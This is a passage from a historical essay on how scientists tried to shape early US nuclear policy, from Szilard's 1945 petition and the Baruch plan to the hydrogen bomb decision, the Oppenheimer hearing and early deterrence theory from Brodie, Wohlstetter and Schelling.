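Szilard's petition of 17 July was clearer. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. The order to bomb had gone out a week earlier. Truman, who was abroad, never saw the petition.

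It might have changed nothing even if it had arrived in June. By then the committee had made its recommendation, the air force was preparing, and the only scientists with regular access had declined to support the main alternative. The panel endorsed one part of the Chicago scientists' case, advising the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China something about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee agreed. But at Potsdam, Truman mentioned to Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

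### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson changed his position several times in ten months. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviets no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as political liberalisation. At Potsdam in July 1945, after seeing Soviet officials up close, he gave Truman an unofficial paper doubting that any system of control could be safe until Russia put its promised constitutional freedoms into practice. Then, on 11 September, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, put control before political reform. He still wanted a freer Russia, but he no longer believed the United States could use the bomb to achieve it.

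Stimson now proposed that, after talking to Britain, the United States approach Moscow directly. It would offer to stop work on bombs if the British and Soviets did the same, to put its existing bombs under seal, and to promise not to use them unless all three governments agreed. In exchange for Soviet restraint, the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy. He particularly wanted to avoid a large international conference because he doubted that the Soviets would take one seriously. He did not say how anyone would verify that each side was keeping the bargain.

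The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, his last day in office. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this confusion partly to the listeners' ignorance of the subject and partly to Stimson's lack of clarity. Patterson, his successor, and Dean Acheson of the State Department supported the proposal, while James Forrestal, the navy secretary, strongly opposed it. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

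Truman accepted Stimson's aim but not his method. In November he and the British and Canadian prime ministers proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, close to the kind of forum Stimson had warned against. According to the Department of Energy, Byrnes liked this route because it let him put off negotiating the substance with the Soviets. Bush drew up a plan in which countries would first share basic science, then open their plants and ore supplies to inspectors, and only at the end turn bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes asked Bush and Groves what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. They suggested that it keep making fissile material, and that the president announce an end to bomb production once negotiations had reached a suitable point.

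Byrnes had hoped that the American monopoly would make the Soviets easier to bargain with. He turned to cooperation when it did not, and not because of anything the scientists wrote. In Moscow that December, the Soviets agreed to the new commission on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

### How the scientists won civilian control

The scientists' lobby had its clearest success in domestic legislation. In October 1945 two congressional allies of the army, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted for the Interim Committee. The bill would have given control of all atomic research and production to a part-time commission, on which serving officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee allowed one day of hearings and prepared to send the bill to the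 full House.

Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the bill, but it alarmed most of the younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and the attempt to rush it through made them angrier. Between October and December, about thirty of them went to Washington, where they briefed members of Congress, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, judges that they "built influence in excess of their numbers". Their tactics were not always consistent. In August the army had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the United States built the bomb. Szilard opposed secrecy, yet he complained that the report gave away too much, because this made the military look like a poor guardian of atomic energy. His complaint had some merit, since the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

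The lobby also had allies with other motives. Officials around Truman disliked the army's bill because the president could not easily control the commission it proposed, and Senator Brien McMahon wanted to lead a Senate committee on atomic energy. Truman withdrew his support from the bill, and in December McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, possibly after a leak from Groves, and support for military control rose until it almost prevailed. McMahon's side had to accept a formal liaison committee through which the armed services could watch and challenge the civilians' decisions.

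Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over the Manhattan Project's plants the following January. The scientists' lobby deserves much of the credit for civilian control, since the May-Johnson bill would probably have passed in autumn 1945 if the lobby hadn't delayed it. But the scientists did not get the openness they wanted, because the Act imposed sweeping secrecy. It also cut off most exchanges with Britain, which broke a promise of collaboration made at Hyde Park that Congress knew nothing about.

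The victory also hurt the effort to establish international control. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into civilian control than into studying the plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the domestic fight made the debate over international control more partisan, because conservatives who had sided with the military on the bill then sided with it on international control too.

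### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Acheson to work out an American position for the new United Nations commission. The committee gave the task to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and led the drafting. The group visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked almost without a break for seven weeks, and produced the most detailed American proposal of the period.

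Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by rejecting the obvious solution, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. They argued that the same reactors and enrichment plants could be used for power or for bombs. If countries ran these facilities themselves, inspectors would have to follow every shipment and judge what the operators intended, in countries that might be trying to deceive them. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching.

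The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities outright. If nobody else could lawfully run a uranium mine or an enrichment plant, an inspector who found one would have found a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also do the most interesting research, which would attract able people and keep it ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Its work would follow roughly these steps:

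1. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take over the mines.
2. It would own and run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
3. It would supply countries with fuel unsuitable for bombs, and would license and inspect their power stations and laboratories.
4. It would spread its own plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning, and plants of their own to seize.
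5. The United States would hand over information, materials and plants in stages, and its bombs last.

The consultants did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing ones. They also relied on "denaturing", mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with other isotopes so that it could fuel a reactor but not a weapon. They admitted that a country with enough skill could undo this. Critics soon said that they had still overstated its value, and on 9 April the State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) reported that Groves had convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess the idea. Diluted uranium now fuels most nuclear power stations and cannot explode unless someone enriches it further, but nobody has found a comparable safeguard for plutonium.

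### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose the 75-year-old financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the proposed international authority but let private companies carry on mining and refining under its supervision. His best-known changes concerned enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed to avoid implying distrust of the Soviets. Baruch wanted certain and immediate punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. He presented his plan to the commission on 14 June 1946.

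Several Americans thought the veto was not worth fighting over. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would either go to war or not, and a UN vote would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected more to the order of the plan's steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue.

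Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a treaty banning atomic weapons, under which countries would destroy their stocks within three months. Controls would come later, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. This reversed the problem with Baruch's plan, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone had checked what the Soviets were doing. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, reported from Moscow that Soviet newspapers had quoted most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described the contents of Baruch's.

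Neither government moved much after that. That October the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In public, Moscow softened its line on inspection. David Holloway, who has studied the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation had warned that opposing the whole idea of verification looked bad. In November, Molotov suggested that the Soviet position include permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

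At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No country could veto the report in the commission, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan could not become a treaty without Soviet consent. Debate continued into 1948.

### Why did control fail?

One answer is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any plan. His crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and he disliked the idea of foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Holloway reads the cables in much the same way. Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but that does not show they thought an agreement possible or desirable. They could also use the talks to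 keep the Americans from gaining any political advantage from their nuclear monopoly.

Other historians put more weight on American terms. Baruch asked the Soviets to reveal their resources first and to accept punishment by a body in which the United States and its allies had a majority. Gromyko's recollection also supports this view, since he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Many American officials did not want to give them up because they saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Red Army in Europe. Baruch's team preferred having no agreement, which would leave the United States ahead, to making real concessions. The historian Shane Maddock reports a harsher view, that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. That seems to go further than the evidence requires, since Baruch would also have refused to compromise if he believed he had already made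 the most generous safe offer.

Secrecy made the American position worse. Groves had persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last for many years, so delay seemed to carry little risk. Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the stockpile was. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, by Zaidi and Dafoe's count, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the figure the next year. Officials might have made a better offer if they had known how little they would be giving up and how soon the Soviets would have bombs anyway. It is harder to see how greater American openness would have persuaded Stalin.

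The order of concessions would have been a problem even for two governments that wanted a deal. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, the Americans would still have had their bombs and would also have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, so they would have known what to bomb. If Gromyko's had broken down halfway, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs and the Soviets could have continued their own bomb program in secret. Smaller steps would have helped only a little, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed targets and threatened the secrecy on which Stalin's rule depended.

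Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had so many causes that removing one would not have changed the outcome. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough either. They think success would have taken something drastic, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior place in the world, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. Their argument is persuasive for 1946, though they warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. It is less conclusive for 1944. Stalin had not yet started his crash programme when Bohr made his proposal, and neither Roosevelt nor Churchill tried it. But Stalin already had a smaller bomb project and good spies, so there is no strong reason to think that a frank approach would have stopped him.

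The table compares the main appeals. The successful ones were for things that powerful people in Washington already had their own reasons to want. Access to leaders mattered less on its own. Bohr and Stimson both had it, but did not get what they asked for.

| Appeal | Access | Timing | How specific was the request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, August 1939 | Roosevelt, through Sachs | Two years before the large bomb effort | Specific and cheap: an official contact, ore and research money | A small committee within days; the large programme only after the British findings |
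| Bohr, 1944 | Met Churchill and Roosevelt | About a year before the first test | Clear about telling Moscow early, vague about how control would work | Both leaders refused and ordered enquiries about him |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Stimson | Days after the Hyde Park note | Fairly specific: share the science, inspect through an international body | Roosevelt died without deciding |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Stimson's office, not Stimson | Ten days after the Interim Committee's recommendation | Specific: demonstrate the bomb first | The scientific panel found no demonstration it could recommend |
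| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | Stimson's office, after the bombing order | The day after the first test | Specific: publish surrender terms and wait for a refusal | Truman never saw it |
| Stimson, September 1945 | Truman and the cabinet | Five weeks after Hiroshima | Specific about approaching Moscow directly, silent on verification | Truman kept the aim but went through the United Nations |
| Scientists' lobby, 1945 to 1946 | Congress, the press and White House officials | While the bill was before Congress | Specific: replace military control with civilian control | Civilian commission, with military liaison and strict secrecy |
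| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, March 1946 | Commissioned by Byrnes | Three months before the United Nations talks | Very detailed, except on when bomb-making would stop | Baruch changed it and the Soviet Union did not accept it |

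## Why did the United States build the hydrogen bomb against its scientific advisers' counsel?

Scientists who lost the arguments of 1944 and 1945 could often blame poor access or bad timing, but in 1949 they had both access and time. The Atomic Energy Act had created a nine-member committee to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission "on scientific and technical matters", as its members wrote in Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952), *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant, Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi were members. The commission asked for its opinion on the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super, before anyone had decided to build one. The committee advised against it and three of the five commissioners agreed, but Truman overruled them three months later.

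### A weapon with no upper limit

Fission bombs have a practical limit on their power. The largest that the United States had tested by the end of 1952 was about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fusion bombs have no such limit, and their fuel is cheap. The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected the first ones to have some hundreds of times the effect of existing bombs, because that was the most an aircraft could carry. A ship or submarine could carry a bigger one.

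Fermi and Rabi estimated that a hydrogen bomb, or "Super," would devastate 150 to 1,000 square miles or more, far larger than any military target. Its fuel was too common to control at the mine, so the Acheson-Lilienthal plan's method of controlling raw materials would not work. But in other ways a ban on fusion bombs looked easier than a ban on fission bombs. The committee knew of no peaceful use for the reaction, so a ban would not deprive anyone of a power station. Nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it, and other countries would probably detect the explosion.

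### What the committee recommended

Eight members met in Washington at the end of October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

All eight advisers opposed an all-out programme, though they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They wanted more fissile material and more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information to make a public statement of policy.

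They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed a majority annex calling for an unqualified commitment never to produce the weapon. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same. They argued that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets used one, and that by holding back, the United States could set an example that put some limit on war.

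Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted the president to say that the United States thought it wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They did not think the pledge needed inspectors, since existing instruments would probably detect a test.

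*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds gaps in both annexes. Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, but they also thought atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super, and they did not explain why the United States would then need a Super of its own. The committee also did not explain why members who had supported slow research on the Super since 1947 now wanted to stop. On 21 October Oppenheimer had told Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the majority annex. Several participants credited Conant with persuading the others.

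### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, the financier Szilard had written to in 1939, was now an atomic energy commissioner. On 5 October he proposed an effort to build the hydrogen bomb, comparable if necessary to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, made the same case to Senator McMahon, and Edward Teller argued for it at Los Alamos.

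Lawrence and Alvarez feared that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on light elements, and that a country behind in atomic bombs had good reason to skip ahead to the next weapon. But Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 after quarrelling with Lavrenti Beria, who ran it for Stalin. Lawrence and Alvarez overestimated the Soviets on thin evidence, just as Groves and the CIA had underestimated them.

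The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the secretary of defence in November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They thought the bomb would be a useful deterrent and do more damage for the money, but they had only a rough idea of how they would use it. Their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the advisory committee that its chief value was psychological, and the head of the Pentagon's liaison committee admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about it.

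Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech and a member of the advisory committee, checked the claim about cost. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. One Super would need the fissile material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium from reactors that could otherwise make fissile material for four more. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. Both his figures and the Joint Chiefs' depended on a design that did not yet exist.

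Supporters had a stronger argument that did not depend on cost. Strauss put it to his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, in three written questions. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two, which were whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. The third was whether the United States could then afford not to have one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked instead whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create.

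### Truman's decision

The commission sent its divided views to Truman in November in the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike opposed the weapon "at this time". Smyth added that it would be easier to reverse a refusal than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two commissioners, Strauss and Gordon Dean, supported the bomb but wanted the government to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to build the bomb only if that failed or looked hopeless.

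Truman asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal; Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb; and Dean Acheson, now secretary of state. Acheson had the deciding voice. After hearing Oppenheimer's case, he asked a colleague how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". The three met only twice. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

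In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested telling the United Nations that the United States would suspend the project once the Soviets accepted adequate control. Truman declined to comment on this at a news conference on 2 February (transcript, Truman Library, 1950). By then he had learned that Klaus Fuchs was a spy. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and fear of what he had passed on helped persuade Truman to issue a secret order on 10 March to prepare for production.

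The majority of the advisers had no good answer to Acheson's question. If Truman had made the promise they wanted and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway, he would have gained nothing. Fermi and Rabi had a better answer, since the government had just shown it could detect a Soviet test from the air. But Karl Compton, a former president of MIT, told Truman that giving up the bomb without inspection was foolish, and officials never turned the pledge into an offer they could make to Moscow.

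Truman could also find eminent scientists on both sides. Compton, Lawrence and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey wanted the bomb, as did most of the physicists at Los Alamos. By late January, Smyth and Pike were wavering in their opposition.

Secrecy probably mattered less than the bomb's opponents believed. After the story leaked in November, Truman barred officials and advisers from discussing the Super in public. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that an open debate might have changed the outcome. But 73 per cent of Americans polled around the time of the announcement supported the decision. In the same poll, about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, and that share rose to 68 per cent by March. A public debate might have pushed Truman to negotiate, but probably not to renounce the bomb. Galison and Bernstein think his decision was virtually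 inevitable, given his own inclinations, his concern about Congress and his respect for Acheson.

### The design arrives in 1951

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi, who helped despite opposing the bomb, calculated that the fuel in Teller's design would probably stop burning. Estimates of the tritium the design needed kept rising. That November Dean, by then the commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

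In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a different design, and within months most of the informed scientists thought it would work. Hans Bethe, who had campaigned against the weapon and hoped it would prove impossible, joined the effort because he thought the Soviets might build one first. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically sweet". If the United States had held back in 1950, it would have given up a struggling research programme with no usable weapon in sight.

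### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, the Dartmouth College president John Dickey and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. The panel's secretary was McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard professor who later became Kennedy's national security adviser.

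Acheson had asked them about long-term arms control, but with the first full test due that autumn, they urged the United States to postpone it and seek an agreement with the Soviets that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. Without tests, neither could develop a reliable one. Each could watch for the other's explosions from outside its borders, so Stalin would not have to admit inspectors. A few months' delay would not have left the United States defenceless, because the American device weighed about 80 tons and, even if it worked, the armed forces would not have a usable weapon for about another eighteen months.

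Hardly anyone in Washington supported the idea. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the strategic and political power they expected from the bomb. Smyth, who had voted against the bomb in 1949, was now outlining ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defence, told colleagues to put the idea out of their minds and said any papers about it should be destroyed. Truman wanted only to postpone the test until after the presidential election, but he failed because the commission's advisers thought even a short delay too wasteful. The United States exploded the device on 1 November, three days before the election.

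The panel had a better answer on verification than the majority of 1949, but by 1952 officials would have had to stop a nearly finished project with a working design, rather than decline to start one.

### Would waiting have worked?

Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the government founded partly to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. He later decided that Oppenheimer's committee had been right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he argued that the United States could have waited at little risk. The country had a large and growing stock of atomic bombs, the explosive power of the partial Soviet design of August 1953 could not be scaled up without limit, and a true Soviet hydrogen bomb came only three years after the American test.

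The dates allow a rough check on York's argument. The United States took about twenty months to go from the Teller-Ulam proposal to a first test, and another sixteen to test a version that an aircraft could carry. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same speed, it would have tested its first device in the spring of 1955 and a deliverable bomb in the summer of 1956. The Soviets dropped their first bomb of this type from an aircraft in November 1955. The Americans would have been behind for less than a year, with more than 2,000 atomic bombs to deter an attack in the meantime.

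This assumes that someone would have had the right idea in time. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the design had come from inspiration and that nobody could have predicted when it would come. Teller considered it a natural outgrowth of earlier work. If Bethe was right, starting late would have been riskier than York's dates suggest. The safest way to wait would have been to keep a few good theorists on the problem and forgo only the test. That was closer to what the panel proposed in 1952 than to what the majority proposed in 1949.

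American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet programme. Bundy argued in the 1980s that the government had missed a chance in 1952 by never seriously considering a test ban, and Barton Bernstein raised the same possibility in a 1989 article on the panel. But David Holloway's account of the Soviet programme in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) makes a successful ban look unlikely. Soviet physicists were studying fusion weapons by 1946, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov proposed the design that they tested in 1953, so the programme did not begin as a response to Truman's decision. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

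Holloway's evidence badly weakens Oppenheimer's claim to Alvarez in October 1949 that the Soviets would not build the hydrogen bomb if the Americans did not. It does much less damage to York's argument, which required only that the United States could be wrong about the Soviets without serious harm. The offer proposed in 1952 would probably have failed while Stalin lived, but he died four months after the American test. His successors might have been easier to deal with, though nobody in Washington could have planned on that. Making the offer would have meant a few months' delay, and Washington would have learned something about Soviet intentions from a refusal.

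### The Oppenheimer hearing

The quarrel turned personal before the first test. In the spring of 1952 Urey and two Berkeley chemists, Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer, wrote to Truman urging him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee. Teller told the FBI that he wanted Oppenheimer out, though he did not think him disloyal. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer.

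In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now led, held a security hearing the following spring. The case against Oppenheimer also rested on his pre-war left-wing associations and on lies he had told security officers during the war. The hearing board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission withdrew his clearance at the end of June 1954, with only Smyth dissenting.

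The testimony largely followed the 1949 division over the hydrogen bomb. All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb then, although several other supporters spoke for him. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he "understood better, and therefore trust more". Many physicists shunned Teller afterwards. The commission's side had expected Lawrence to testify, but he stayed away, partly because he was ill and partly because he feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters or losing money for his laboratory.

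The effect on later advisers is hard to measure, since people rarely record the advice they decide not to give. But anyone with a clearance could now see that an opinion they gave in confidence, at the government's request, might be used as evidence against them years later. Bush complained to the board that it seemed to be trying a man for his opinions.

Dissent did not always end an adviser's career. Rabi had signed the harsher of the two annexes, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee, and Bethe went on advising the government for decades. Both had worked on the hydrogen bomb once Truman decided to build it. An adviser could apparently object beforehand and keep his place if he then helped. But Oppenheimer's enemies believed that he had kept obstructing the programme. The government vacated the decision against him in December 2022, fifty-five years after his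 death, finding that the commission had broken its own rules.

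## How did deterrence become the aim of nuclear strategy, and did war plans follow?

While physicists argued over which bombs the United States should build, a few economists and political scientists were working out what purpose the bombs served. By the mid-1960s American leaders had adopted much of these scholars' vocabulary. Finding out whether the armed forces also changed their plans requires comparing declared policy (what a government says about how it would use a weapon) with war plans (the operational documents that set targets, weapons and timing).

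### Brodie's argument

In 1946 Bernard Brodie, a Yale political scientist known for his work on sea power, wrote that armed forces must now exist chiefly to avert wars. Most writers on the bomb then thought it favoured the attacker, and Oppenheimer had called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A government that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few days later would have gained very little, and even a victor would suffer more damage than any defeated country in history. A good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack.

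Brodie's first priority was therefore to guarantee retaliation. He wanted a separate force with its bombs and carriers hidden on scattered reservations, underground where possible. The force would be isolated from civilian life so that nobody could divert it to help bombed cities. Its commander could strike back on his own authority once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because his superiors might be dead.

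He also argued, in another chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), that having more bombs than the enemy would stop mattering. He expected the bombs to be used on cities, and a country has only so many. The United States had 92 with more than 100,000 people, and an attacker who had destroyed those would gain little from further bombs. If 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. Nor did he think air defence could restore the old kind of safety, because an attacker with 5,000 bombs who needed 500 hits could lose nine bombs in ten and still succeed.

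Brodie knew that governments would build more bombs than they needed, since nobody could work out the critical number in advance. He also assumed, less soundly, that nobody would waste a bomb on anything smaller than a city. "One does not shoot rabbits with elephant guns", he wrote. Once bombs became plentiful, planners aimed them at airfields and later at missile sites, and that list of targets grows whenever the enemy builds another. The size of an arsenal could then matter again, because a side with enough weapons might hope to destroy the other side's before they left the ground.

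A surviving copy of the February 1946 draft is dated 25 March and marked as the property of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff and later president. He may not have read it, but Brodie's ideas had reached his office within weeks. Brodie thought the gravest danger was that military leaders would fail to adjust their planning to the bomb, and he had seen no public sign that they had begun to.

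### Wohlstetter and the bases

In 1951 the air force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute it funded, for advice on choosing overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the study. His team asked how many bombers would be left if the Soviets struck first. The more obvious question was how to get bombers to Soviet targets cheaply, and bases near the Soviet Union did well on that test because they saved fuel and tanker aircraft.

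Nearby bases did badly on that test. He later estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against them as they could at intercontinental range, with more than twice the accuracy and little warning. The better arrangement was to keep bombers in the United States and use foreign bases mainly for refuelling, especially on the way home. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) reports that the air force decided early in the 1950s to bring many of its bombers back. This idea took effect faster than any other in this story, perhaps because it protected the air force's own aircraft and did not require changing the targets.

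The 1958 paper was an attack on the common belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear:

1. It must be affordable and safe to run year after year in peacetime.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its aircraft or missiles must have the range to reach their targets.
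5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy the targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Every system he considered did badly on at least one of these. Submarines were hard to find, but also hard to reach with orders if the enemy jammed the radio or destroyed the communication centres. The small warheads on the new Polaris and Minuteman missiles might fail against shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but it would take about 60 if the city had strong shelters.

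### Why survival matters more than numbers

Suppose a country keeps its bombers at 100 bases and an attacker aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its base, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so about one base survives. If the defender makes the bases harder to destroy and the chance per warhead falls to 50 per cent, the chance that both fail rises to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, so about 25 bases survive. Without that protection, the defender would need 2,500 bases for about 25 to survive.

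That last figure holds only if the attacker can keep aiming two warheads at every base. If he had only 200 warheads and the defender went from 100 bases to 200, he could aim one at each, and about 20 bases would survive. So adding bases helps against an attacker who cannot add warheads. But Wohlstetter thought the defender would lose a competition to add bases against missiles, because a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing sixteen million might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

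The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that one warhead's failure does not change the chance that the other will fail. Real failures often have a common cause. If the attacker has the wrong coordinates for a base, both warheads will miss it. If all failures were shared in this way, the second warhead would add nothing, and about ten bases would survive the 90 per cent attack instead of one. An average of one survivor is also unreliable, because even with independent failures there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that no base survives.

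Wohlstetter's own example was more extreme. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviets had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the chance of one of those bombers surviving, even in a very strong shelter, was about one in a million. The Soviets would have a thousand missiles for each bomber, so the odds would be that bad even if each missile had less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying its target.

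His reasoning about deterrence was better than his assessment of the Soviet threat. He warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready in 1961. Air Force Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* endorsed him and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". His argument did not support this conclusion, because more bombers on exposed bases would mostly have given the Soviets more to destroy in one attack.

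### Schelling and mutual fear

While Wohlstetter asked whether the United States could survive a first strike, Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, asked what happens when both sides doubt that they could survive one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he imagined a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each holding a gun. Both may want only for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could multiply in this way between two rational players who both understood their situation.

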